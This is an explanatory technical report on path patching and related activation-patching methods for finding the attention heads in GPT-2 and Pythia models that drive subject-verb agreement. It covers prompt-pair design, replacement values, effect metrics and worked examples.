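# Path patching for locating the attention heads behind grammatical behaviour in small language models

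## Attention heads, small language models and tests of grammar

Path patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, takes one component's output from the second run, inserts it into the first, and lets the change travel only along chosen routes to the model's answer. If the answer shifts, the component affects the behaviour through those routes. Here the components are mostly attention heads, which carry information from one word of the prompt to another, and the behaviour is grammatical, such as preferring *are* to *is* after "The keys to the cabinet". Many studies of grammar use a less precise method, activation patching, which swaps a head's whole output and lets the change spread along every route, so it is worth checking which method a study used before comparing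 results.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer stretch of text follows by multiplication, one factor per token. For "The keys are":

$$P(\text{The keys are})=P(\text{The})\times P(\text{keys}\mid\text{The})\times P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys})$$

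Much of this research uses GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, OpenAI trained the model on 40GB of data, solely to predict each word from all the words before it. Nobody gave it rules of grammar, so any regularity in how it handles singular and plural verbs comes from that training.

A language model first computes a logit, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for *are* is 2 higher than the logit for *is*, then *are* is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Patching studies often measure the logit difference for this reason.

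The models are transformers, and the easiest way to follow a patching experiment is to picture a transformer as a series of additions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set the architecture out this way. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (its learned list of numbers). Every layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP, a small feedforward network:

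$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, to produce the logits. Because the final vector is a sum, each head and each MLP makes its own contribution to the gap between the *are* and *is* logits. That contribution is the dot product of its output with the *are* column minus the *is* column. Just before the unembedding, a normalisation step rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up exactly only while that factor stays fixed.

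An MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. It works on one position at a time, so the MLP at *cabinet* has no access to *keys* unless an attention head has already moved information from there. The search for the mechanism behind agreement therefore starts with the heads, though the MLPs may still do considerable processing on the information they receive.

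### What an attention head does

Take a head at the last token of "The keys to the cabinet", where the model must produce a verb. The head has four learned matrices. It multiplies the residual stream at *cabinet* by the first to get a query, and the residual stream at every position so far by the second to get one key per position. The dot product of the query with each key, after scaling and a softmax, gives a set of attention weights that sum to one. The third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and the fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, where the head adds it at *cabinet*. In symbols, for a head of width $d_h$ at position $i$:

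$$a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

"Read", "write" and "attend" are the field's shorthand for these multiplications and additions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the formula has two independent parts. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output determine what it moves from there. For example, a head's query at *cabinet* might match the key vectors of subject nouns, so that nearly all its weight falls on the word *keys*. The head might then copy the noun's plural number, its meaning, or something irrelevant to the verb. The attention weights would look the same in each case, so they are weak evidence of what the head contributes.

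Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not affect one another. Heads in different layers can, because a later head reads a stream to which earlier heads have added. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a stripped-down model of two layers, one head in each, keeping only the part of each head that moves information. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$f(x)=xW_U+xW^1W_U+xW^2W_U+xW^1W^2W_U$$

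Here $W^1$ and $W^2$ stand for the two heads and $W_U$ for the unembedding. Each term is a path from input to output that passes through neither head, one of them, or both in turn. The earlier head's direct effect on the output is the term $xW^1W_U$, and its total effect also includes the path through both heads. In a real transformer, the earlier head's output can also enter the later head's query or key and change where that head attends.

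In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path to the output can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. That makes $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, before counting MLPs or token positions, so no one tests them all.

### Which models count as small

This report covers models ranging from toy models to those with about two billion parameters (learned numbers), the size of Google's Gemma 2B. Researchers usually study GPT-2 small. They also often use Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for research (*Pythia*, 2023).

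| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 |

Papers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 13.7 is head 7 of layer 13. A larger model does not always have more heads; Pythia-1B has fewer than Pythia-160M. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP runs after its attention heads, while in Pythia (Biderman and colleagues) the two run in parallel. A head's output can therefore pass through the MLP of its own layer in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

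Toy models are smaller still. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also omits the MLPs, so the residual stream is just the sum of the embeddings and the head outputs.

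Researchers work on small models partly because, with only 144 heads, they can patch every head in turn, over many prompts, on modest hardware. The Pythia models also let researchers study changes during training, since Biderman and colleagues trained every model on its data in the same order and released 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. Elhage and colleagues chose attention-only models for clarity and because, as they acknowledge, they had much less success in understanding MLPs.

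Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue for generality in *Interpretability in the Wild* by comparing the close study of one small model to biologists' work on model organisms. Geneticists learned a good deal about other animals from fruit flies, but they also checked those animals. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. A finding about head 13.7 of one model has been shown only for that model until someone repeats the experiment on others.

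### Agreement, distractors and minimal pairs

English verbs agree with their subjects in number. Bock and Miller (1991) explain in *Broken Agreement* that verbs other than *be* show number only in the third person of the present tense (*the boy runs*, *the boys run*), so tests of agreement use only present-tense verbs and forms of *be*.

The hard part of subject-verb agreement is finding the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with *keys*, even though *cabinet* is right next to it. *Cabinet* is a distractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. Linguists usually call it an "attractor". Distractors also cause people to make mistakes. Bock and Miller collected errors such as "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated", then had speakers complete sentence fragments designed to provoke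 them. A plural noun next to the verb had a large effect on the error rate. The noun's animacy and the length of the intervening phrase made no difference.

Distractors matter for testing because most sentences are too easy. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, drew about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained networks to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. As a baseline, they trained one network on only the common nouns of each sentence, without prepositions, verbs or other clues to structure. Its error rate was only 4.2% overall, but 46.4% when the last noun before the verb was a distractor. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary text after learning very little syntax. Similarly, an attention head that finds the subject and one that finds the nearest noun can look identical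 on sentences without distractors.

The standard way to test grammar more widely is with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is acceptable. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Six of the sets concern subject-verb agreement, with pairs like "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A program generates the sentences from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the grammatical contrast between them remains.

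A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. In the casseroles example, both sentences start with the same two words, so the probabilities of those words cancel. The comparison then depends on the probabilities of the verb and of *Kayla* after it, so the BLiMP score is close to, but not identical to, a logit difference at the verb. To check the labels, 20 people judged each of a sample of pairs. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time and individual judges 88.6%, which is a fairer ceiling for a model than 100%.

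In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) gathered the BLiMP scores that 25 papers report for transformers. Median accuracy is above 85% in every agreement category, but below 75% in categories including pronoun binding and negative polarity items (words like *ever* that need a negative or similar context). This helps explain why agreement appeals to researchers who use patching, since they cannot locate the source of a behaviour that the model does not reliably show. Graichen and colleagues also warn that BLiMP covers only what fits into a minimal pair and averages over quite different cases, so a good category score does not guarantee that a model handles a particular construction well.

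### From behaviour to parts

BLiMP tests only a model's behaviour, so even a perfect score does not show which parts of the model produce that behaviour or what those parts compute. Path patching is a tool for finding the parts, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues are explicit that this kind of localisation does not consider what the parts compute. If path patching picks out a head that matters for *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", the head may be copying the grammatical number of *keys*, cancelling the influence of *cabinet*, or affecting where a later head attends. Distinguishing these possibilities takes further experiments.

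An older method is the probe, a separate classifier trained to recover some property, such as a noun's number, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can show that it does only by changing something inside the model and observing the output. Only 19% of the 337 papers on transformers and syntax that Graichen and colleagues reviewed did this.

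Path patching is based on causal mediation analysis, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001 with a medical example. A drug affects a disease directly, but it also gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

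In their running example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the response is the probability of *he* divided by that of *she*. The total effect of changing *nurse* to *man* is the proportional change in this ratio. To measure the direct effect, they make the edit but hold one component at the value it had for *nurse*. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the text alone and set only that component to the value it would have for *man*. As they point out in a longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a network can process the same sentence any number of times, whereas a clinical trial cannot give the same patient both treatments. For attention heads, they replaced only the attention weights, which determine where the head reads, rather than the head's whole output.

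Later work uses the term "direct effect" differently. Vig and colleagues use it for the part of the text edit's effect that bypasses the component under study. Two years later, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. They call a head's effect direct if it reaches the output without passing through another head. A head's total effect in this later sense, which combines every route, is close to what Vig and colleagues call an indirect effect.

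Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then generalised the technique from links between chosen heads to any set of paths from input to output. Wang and colleagues look for a path whose replacement changes the answer, whereas in the general version a researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds the other prompt into all the other paths, and checks how far the answer stays the same.

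## Building clean and corrupted prompt pairs

Every form of patching needs a second prompt, and that prompt determines what the experiment can find. If a head produces the same output on both prompts, swapping the outputs has no effect, even if the model needs that head to answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with *Rome*. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that depend on the landmark, and pairing it with an Italian translation locates those that depend on the language. A researcher could compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

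The choice of which words to corrupt can greatly affect the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) returned to a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct next word is *Mary*. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads, which they call name movers, that copy the name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second *John*, patching missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first *John* and *Mary* instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that changing the second *John* traces information about which name is the answer, or where it stands, whereas changing the first two names traces where the model processes the names themselves.

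### Two nouns, four prompts

For agreement, the two nouns in "The keys to the cabinet" can each be singular or plural, which gives four prompts.

| | Second noun singular | Second noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject singular** | The key to the cabinet (*is*) | The key to the cabinets (*is*) |
| **Subject plural** | The keys to the cabinet (*are*) | The keys to the cabinets (*are*) |

Moving down a column changes only the subject's number, and the correct verb changes with it. A head that carries the subject's number to the last word produces different outputs on the two prompts, so swapping those outputs shifts the model's preference between *is* and *are*. A head that responds only to *cabinet* produces the same output on both prompts, so swapping has no effect.

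Moving along a row changes only the second noun, which is a distractor in the two prompts where its number differs from the subject's. Patching then picks out heads that respond to the distractor. The correct verb stays the same, so the relevant measurement is how much the model's preference for it weakens. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject.

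Changing both nouns at once, from "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinets", would probably give a larger but less useful effect. A head that copies the subject's number and a head that copies the nearest noun's number would both respond, so the result would not distinguish them.

Even the single-noun swaps don't rule out every explanation. In all four prompts the subject is both the first noun and the second word, so a head that always attends to the second word would look just like a head that finds subjects. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that head 0.10 of GPT-2 small always attended to the second word of their prompts. Phrases like "The friend that the lawyers like", where the verb agrees with the second noun, help distinguish the two kinds of head.

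In the distractor swap, *cabinet* is the last word of the prompt, and the model predicts the verb at that position. The number of *cabinet* is therefore already available there, and no head has to carry it from elsewhere. Finding heads that move a distractor's number between positions requires a prompt with at least one word after the distractor, such as "The keys to the cabinet usually".

### Choosing the words

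A patch copies the vector at one position into the same position of the other run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. If a tokenizer kept *key* whole but split *keys* in two, every later word in the *keys* prompt would shift by one position, and the patch would put the vector for *to* where the other prompt has *the*. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged text, omits pairs of unequal length from its patching experiments.

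The verbs should also be single tokens, because the logit difference compares one token with another. If a tokenizer split *runs* into *run* and *s*, the singular and plural verbs would begin with the same token, and the model would choose between them one token later. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, faced this problem in 29 languages, many with long verb forms. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token and included the earlier tokens in the prompt. Their prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", which keeps the positions aligned but is very different from ordinary text. Requiring single-token words limits the results in English too, because the words that tokenizers keep whole are mostly common ones.

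Singular and plural subjects should be equally frequent, because a model may favour one verb form whatever the subject. Suppose it always gives *is* an extra logit of 1, and the subject's number adds 2 to the correct verb. The correct verb then leads by 3 after singular subjects and by 1 after plural ones. If an ablation removes all information about the subject's number, the lead falls from 3 to 1 on singular prompts, a loss of 67%, and from 1 to −1 on plural prompts, a loss of 200%. Over a balanced set, the average lead falls from 2 to 0, a loss of 100%, which correctly reflects the removal of all that information.

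Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching*, an essay on a faster approximation to patching, that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards *John* over *Mary*, a third of the total difference of 3. This bias cancels when each prompt also appears with the names' roles reversed. In subject-verb agreement, Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 favoured the correct verb by a larger margin after plural subjects than after singular ones in every type of sentence they tried. The second nouns also need balancing, because if plural subjects mostly came with plural second nouns, the two-by-two design would come closer to changing both nouns at once.

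Finally, the model should get both prompts in a pair right before anyone patches it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that follow the *key* and *cabinet* pattern, and counts a pair as correct only if the model prefers *is* for one prompt and *are* for the other. A model that always prefers *is* has learned nothing about agreement, but it would score 50% if each prompt counted separately. Under the stricter rule it scores zero. The Pythia models went through a stage of always preferring *is* early in training.

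Gidi and colleagues go further and discard every prompt on which the model fails, so that the patching results describe one successful process rather than a mixture of successes and errors. They accept that their results therefore apply only to successful cases. This is a serious restriction for work on distractors, because the errors that Yao and colleagues saw in the fully trained Pythia-1B came from prompts whose second noun differed in number from the subject. Discarding failures would remove the prompts on which the distractor had the most influence.

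### Where the replacement values come from

Researchers use replacement values from matched partner prompts or random prompts, or they use averages, zeros or noise. Each choice removes something different.

| Source | What replaces the head's output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | Its output on a prompt that differs in one property | Misses whatever the two prompts share |
| Random prompt | Its output on an unrelated prompt | Changes many properties at once, and may leave number unchanged by chance |
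| Average | Its mean output over many prompts | May resemble no output the head ever produces |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Also removes constant contributions that later layers rely on |
| Gaussian noise | Its output after random numbers are added to the embeddings of key words | Can put the model in states it never met in training |

Replacing a head's output with its average over the prompts works well for removing information about grammatical number if the prompts have equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. The singular and plural parts of the output then average to a midpoint, while the features common to all the prompts remain. If 80% of the subjects were singular, the average would carry a singular signal. The replacement would then leave some information about number on singular prompts and push the model towards the singular verb on plural prompts.

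*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, even though it looks neutral. A head might add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers might have adapted to it during training. In that case, zeroing the head disrupts those layers even if the head carries no information about the sentence. The paper describes one alternative, optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss.

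Finlayson and colleagues got different results in GPT-2 small depending on how they changed the attention heads. They first gave each head the value it would have had if the subject's number were swapped. About half the effects were positive and half negative, they added up to roughly zero for most sentence types, and they formed no consistent pattern, so the researchers thought they might be noise. When they set the heads to zero instead, head 0.10 had a strong effect throughout. They took this as a sign that attention in the lowest layer contributes information about particular words and not about sentence structure. It is also possible that 0.10 provides something the model needs for both singular and plural subjects, which would remain when the number is swapped but be lost when the head is zeroed.

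Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with matched prompts. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger or rounder one, and they wanted to find which heads use N to produce that continuation. They tested one head at a time, giving it either the same prompt with Gaussian noise added to the number or a prompt with a different number, while the rest of the model received the original prompt.

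| Probability that the continuation is a number | Noise | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Head 5.6 changed | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 changed | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads changed | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise may make the token stop resembling a number, so the heads no longer provide that information and the model becomes less likely to predict another number. Replacing 37 with 62 changes the value, but the token is still a number, so the heads behave as before.

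Other measurements support this explanation. Noise in head 5.6 changed the model's whole output distribution by a KL divergence (defined below) of 0.025, but the change was only 0.006 over numerical continuations alone. Most of the disruption was therefore outside the choice between numbers. With another number as the input, the two figures were 0.011 and 0.008, so most of that smaller change concerned which number came next.

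Both experiments are valid. The matched prompt correctly leaves these heads out when the question is how the model uses the value of N, but it is useless for studying how the model recognises a number in the first place. Similarly, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" both call for a present-tense verb, so patching between them cannot find heads that help the model predict that a verb is coming. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow changes like these to learn what each component tracks, then confirming a proposed circuit on prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

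Another problem with noise is that it seems to damage the mechanism as well as removing the information, although Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this tentative. They compared noise with swapping in a similar word, and the two methods detected different heads in the *John* and *Mary* task, whichever metric they used. On clean prompts, the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise divides the attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that direct the name movers, the model recovered its preference fully after a name swap (a logit difference of 1.04) but much less well after noise (0.49). Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and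 Nanda recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

The choice still matters after the heads have been found. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed by replacing everything outside it. The circuit reproduced less of the model's behaviour when the replacement values came from individual prompts than when they were averages. The gap was statistically significant for whole components but not for individual connections.

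### Measuring the effect

The logit difference is the most common measure in this research. For two single tokens it is the same as the log-probability ratio:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{P(\textit{are})}{P(\textit{is})}=\text{logit}(\textit{are})-\text{logit}(\textit{is})$$

Yao and colleagues average this ratio over their prompts and call the result the agreement gap. Finlayson and colleagues averaged relative changes in the probability ratio without taking logarithms, which gives a few very confident predictions a lot of weight. For example, ratios of 10 and 1,000 have an average of 505, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100.

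To compare heads across models or sets of prompts, researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the two unpatched runs. When the patch puts a clean value into the corrupted run, the normalised recovery is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 3 for "The keys to the cabinet" (clean) and −2 for "The key to the cabinet" (corrupted). If inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises $\Delta$ to −0.5, the recovery is (−0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 30%. A recovery of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it restored the whole preference. A negative value means the head's clean output pushed the model towards the verb that is wrong for the clean prompt.

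A recovery of 50% can be misleading, because a patch can reach it just by breaking the model. If $\Delta$ is 2.5 in the clean run and −2.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that leaves the model with no preference brings $\Delta$ to 0 and scores 50%. Nanda warns about this for pairs whose two answers mirror each other, as in agreement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately to see whether the correct one rose or the incorrect one merely fell.

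Normalising is also risky for distractor swaps, where the two unpatched runs may have similar values of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 3.5 for "The keys to the cabinets" and 3 for "The keys to the cabinet", a shift of only 0.1 counts as 20% of the difference, so the raw change in logits is safer here.

Probability is easier to understand than logits, but it distorts the size of effects. If *is* and *are* were the only options, raising $\Delta$ from −1 to 1 would increase the probability of *are* from 27% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two percentage points. A head that contributes 2 logits in both cases would look crucial in the first and nearly irrelevant in the second. Accuracy is cruder still, because a head that makes a real contribution may never switch the model from the wrong verb to the right one by itself.

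Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda give the example of head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of the right name. The right name had a probability of 0.03 in their corrupted run, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Patching head 11.10 reduced it by 0.022, too little to meet their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the average effect. The logit difference has no lower limit, and they detected the head when they used it.

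KL divergence compares the model's entire output distribution before and after the patch. With $P$ as the original distribution and $Q$ as the patched one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the distributions match. A head that raises *is* and *are* equally, at the expense of *in* and *of*, affects the KL divergence but not the logit difference. For finding heads that carry number, this makes the logit difference the better choice, since it ignores the general question of whether a verb comes next. KL divergence is more useful for checking whether a patch has had side effects.

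Averaging can hide errors when a metric takes both positive and negative values. Suppose that ablating a head raises the correct verb's lead by 2 logits on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average change is zero, so the head appears irrelevant even though it affects every prompt. The average absolute change is 2 logits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend metrics such as average KL divergence, which is never negative, so that errors cannot cancel.

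But this cancellation also makes balanced prompts useful. A head that always favours *are* by 1 logit helps on plural subjects and hurts on singular ones, so its effect averages zero, which is the right result for a head that carries no information about the subject. A head that helps after prepositional phrases and hurts after relative clauses also averages zero, but this average hides how its effect depends on sentence structure. Reporting the results separately for each cell of the design, or each type of sentence, distinguishes the two cases.

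### Which run receives the patch

A researcher can insert corrupted values into the clean run or clean values into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, though neither has to involve random noise. Noising tests whether the model needs a component's clean value to keep its answer, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer.

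Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose two heads each carry the subject's number to the last word, and either is enough for the model to choose the right verb. Noising one head does not change the verb because the other still carries the number, so neither head seems important. Denoising either head restores the right verb, so both seem important. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these arrangements to OR and AND gates.

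Patching results also depend on where a component sits in the network. In another invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. A head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a later neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effect of everything before it. A late head can therefore have a high denoising score even if most of the computation happens earlier.

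Heimersheim and Nanda base this advice on hypothetical circuits and their own experience. Zhang and Nanda did not test it, since they only put clean values into corrupted runs and left the comparison to future work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran both directions on GPT-2 small, patching connections between components instead of whole heads. One of their three tasks tested a form of agreement, where "Many girls insulted" should continue with *themselves* and not *herself*. For circuits of the same size, removing one found with both directions did more damage than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that noising had missed alternative routes. Circuits found with both directions also varied less between repeated searches. With one search method and 1,000 connections, two circuits for the agreement task differed by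 about 20 fewer connections on average than with noising alone.

However, patching in either direction finds components whose contributions simply add together. Chen and colleagues found that these additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND and OR connections.

Either prompt in an agreement pair can be the clean one, so the same intervention can have two labels. Inserting a head's output for *key* into the run on *keys* is noising if *keys* is the clean prompt and denoising if *key* is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes this about its own reversible pairs and analyses each direction separately, because a model may not represent the two alternatives symmetrically.

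Models may well process singular and plural subjects asymmetrically. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 might treat plural verbs as the default, which would explain its larger margins after plural subjects. If so, a head might write a signal for singular subjects and almost nothing for plural ones. Patching its singular output into a plural run would then add a signal, and patching in the other direction would remove one, so the two effects could differ in size. Gidi and colleagues run every contrast in both directions. If a study runs only one, a head's rank is hard to interpret unless the study reports which prompt supplied the values and which received them.

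## Patching one path from a head to the output

### Activation patching and total effects

To test a head by activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", overwrites the head's output with the saved one, and recomputes everything after the head. The change in the logit difference is the head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list other names for this experiment, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

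Everything after the changed head recomputes, so the score includes later heads' responses to the change. An early head can therefore score highly because it affects the output through a later head. In the *John* and *Mary* task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small affect where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues replaced these four heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The name movers supply the name, but this result alone could suggest that the four heads do.

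A total effect can also be misleadingly small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. The correct token's logit often fell by less than the head had been contributing, an effect they call self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

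Activation patching also can't distinguish between two ways of connecting the same heads. Suppose that head B reads the output of head A, and that both affect the verb. A might affect the verb only through B, or A might affect it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish these arrangements, because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

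### A worked example with two heads

Suppose head A writes $a=+1$ when the subject is plural and $a=-1$ when it is singular. A later head B reads A's output and writes $b=2a$. The logit difference between *are* and *is* is

$$\Delta = 0.5a + b$$

On the clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", $a=1$ and $b=2$, so $\Delta=2.5$. On the corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet", both signs flip and $\Delta=-2.5$. The table shows the results of inserting corrupted values into the clean run in different ways.

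| Intervention | $a$ reaching the output directly | $b$ | $\Delta$ | Fall in $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Activation patching A | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Path patching A to the output | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Path patching B to the output | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Path patching A through B | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 4 |

Activation patching attributes the whole difference of 5 between the two prompts to A, but only 1 of that comes from A's own contribution to the output. The other 4 comes from B's response to A. Ranking the heads by activation patching would therefore put A first, while ranking them by direct effect would put B first. Both rankings are correct, but the first includes a head's effect through other heads and the second doesn't.

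The last two rows match because B gets all its information about the subject from A. Adding them would count the same 4 logits twice. If B also got the subject's number from a third head, patching B to the output would have a larger effect than patching A through B.

### The procedure, step by step

To measure a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues hold all the other heads at their clean values. For a pair of prompts, the procedure is:

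1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head, along with the logit difference.
3. Choose a sender. Run the clean prompt again, setting the sender to its corrupted output and every other head to its clean output. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
4. Read the logits at the last token and calculate the new logit difference. The change from step 2 is the sender's direct effect.
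5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head, and average each head's effect over many prompt pairs.

The published algorithm has one more run. It saves the value that reaches the receiver in step 3, inserts it into a fresh run on the clean prompt, and recomputes everything after the receiver. This run is essential when the receiver is a later head's query, key or value. When the researcher wants the effect on the logits, the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that, so the extra run would produce the same logits as step 4.

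Freezing the other heads only affects those in layers after the sender's. Heads in earlier layers, or in the sender's own layer, do not receive the sender's output, so they would have their clean values anyway. When the sender is in the last layer, this procedure therefore gives the same result as activation patching.

When Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, only a few heads in the final layers had large direct effects. Patching any of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply reduced the preference for the right name, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The four heads from layers 7 and 8 did not have large direct effects, even though swapping their outputs had reversed the answer.

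Patching the path from each head to the output in GPT-2 small takes 146 runs for one pair of prompts: two to save the outputs and one for each of the 144 heads. Activation patching every head takes the same number. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, or more than 29,000 runs, though a computer can process many prompts at once. It can also skip the layers before the sender, since nothing changes there.

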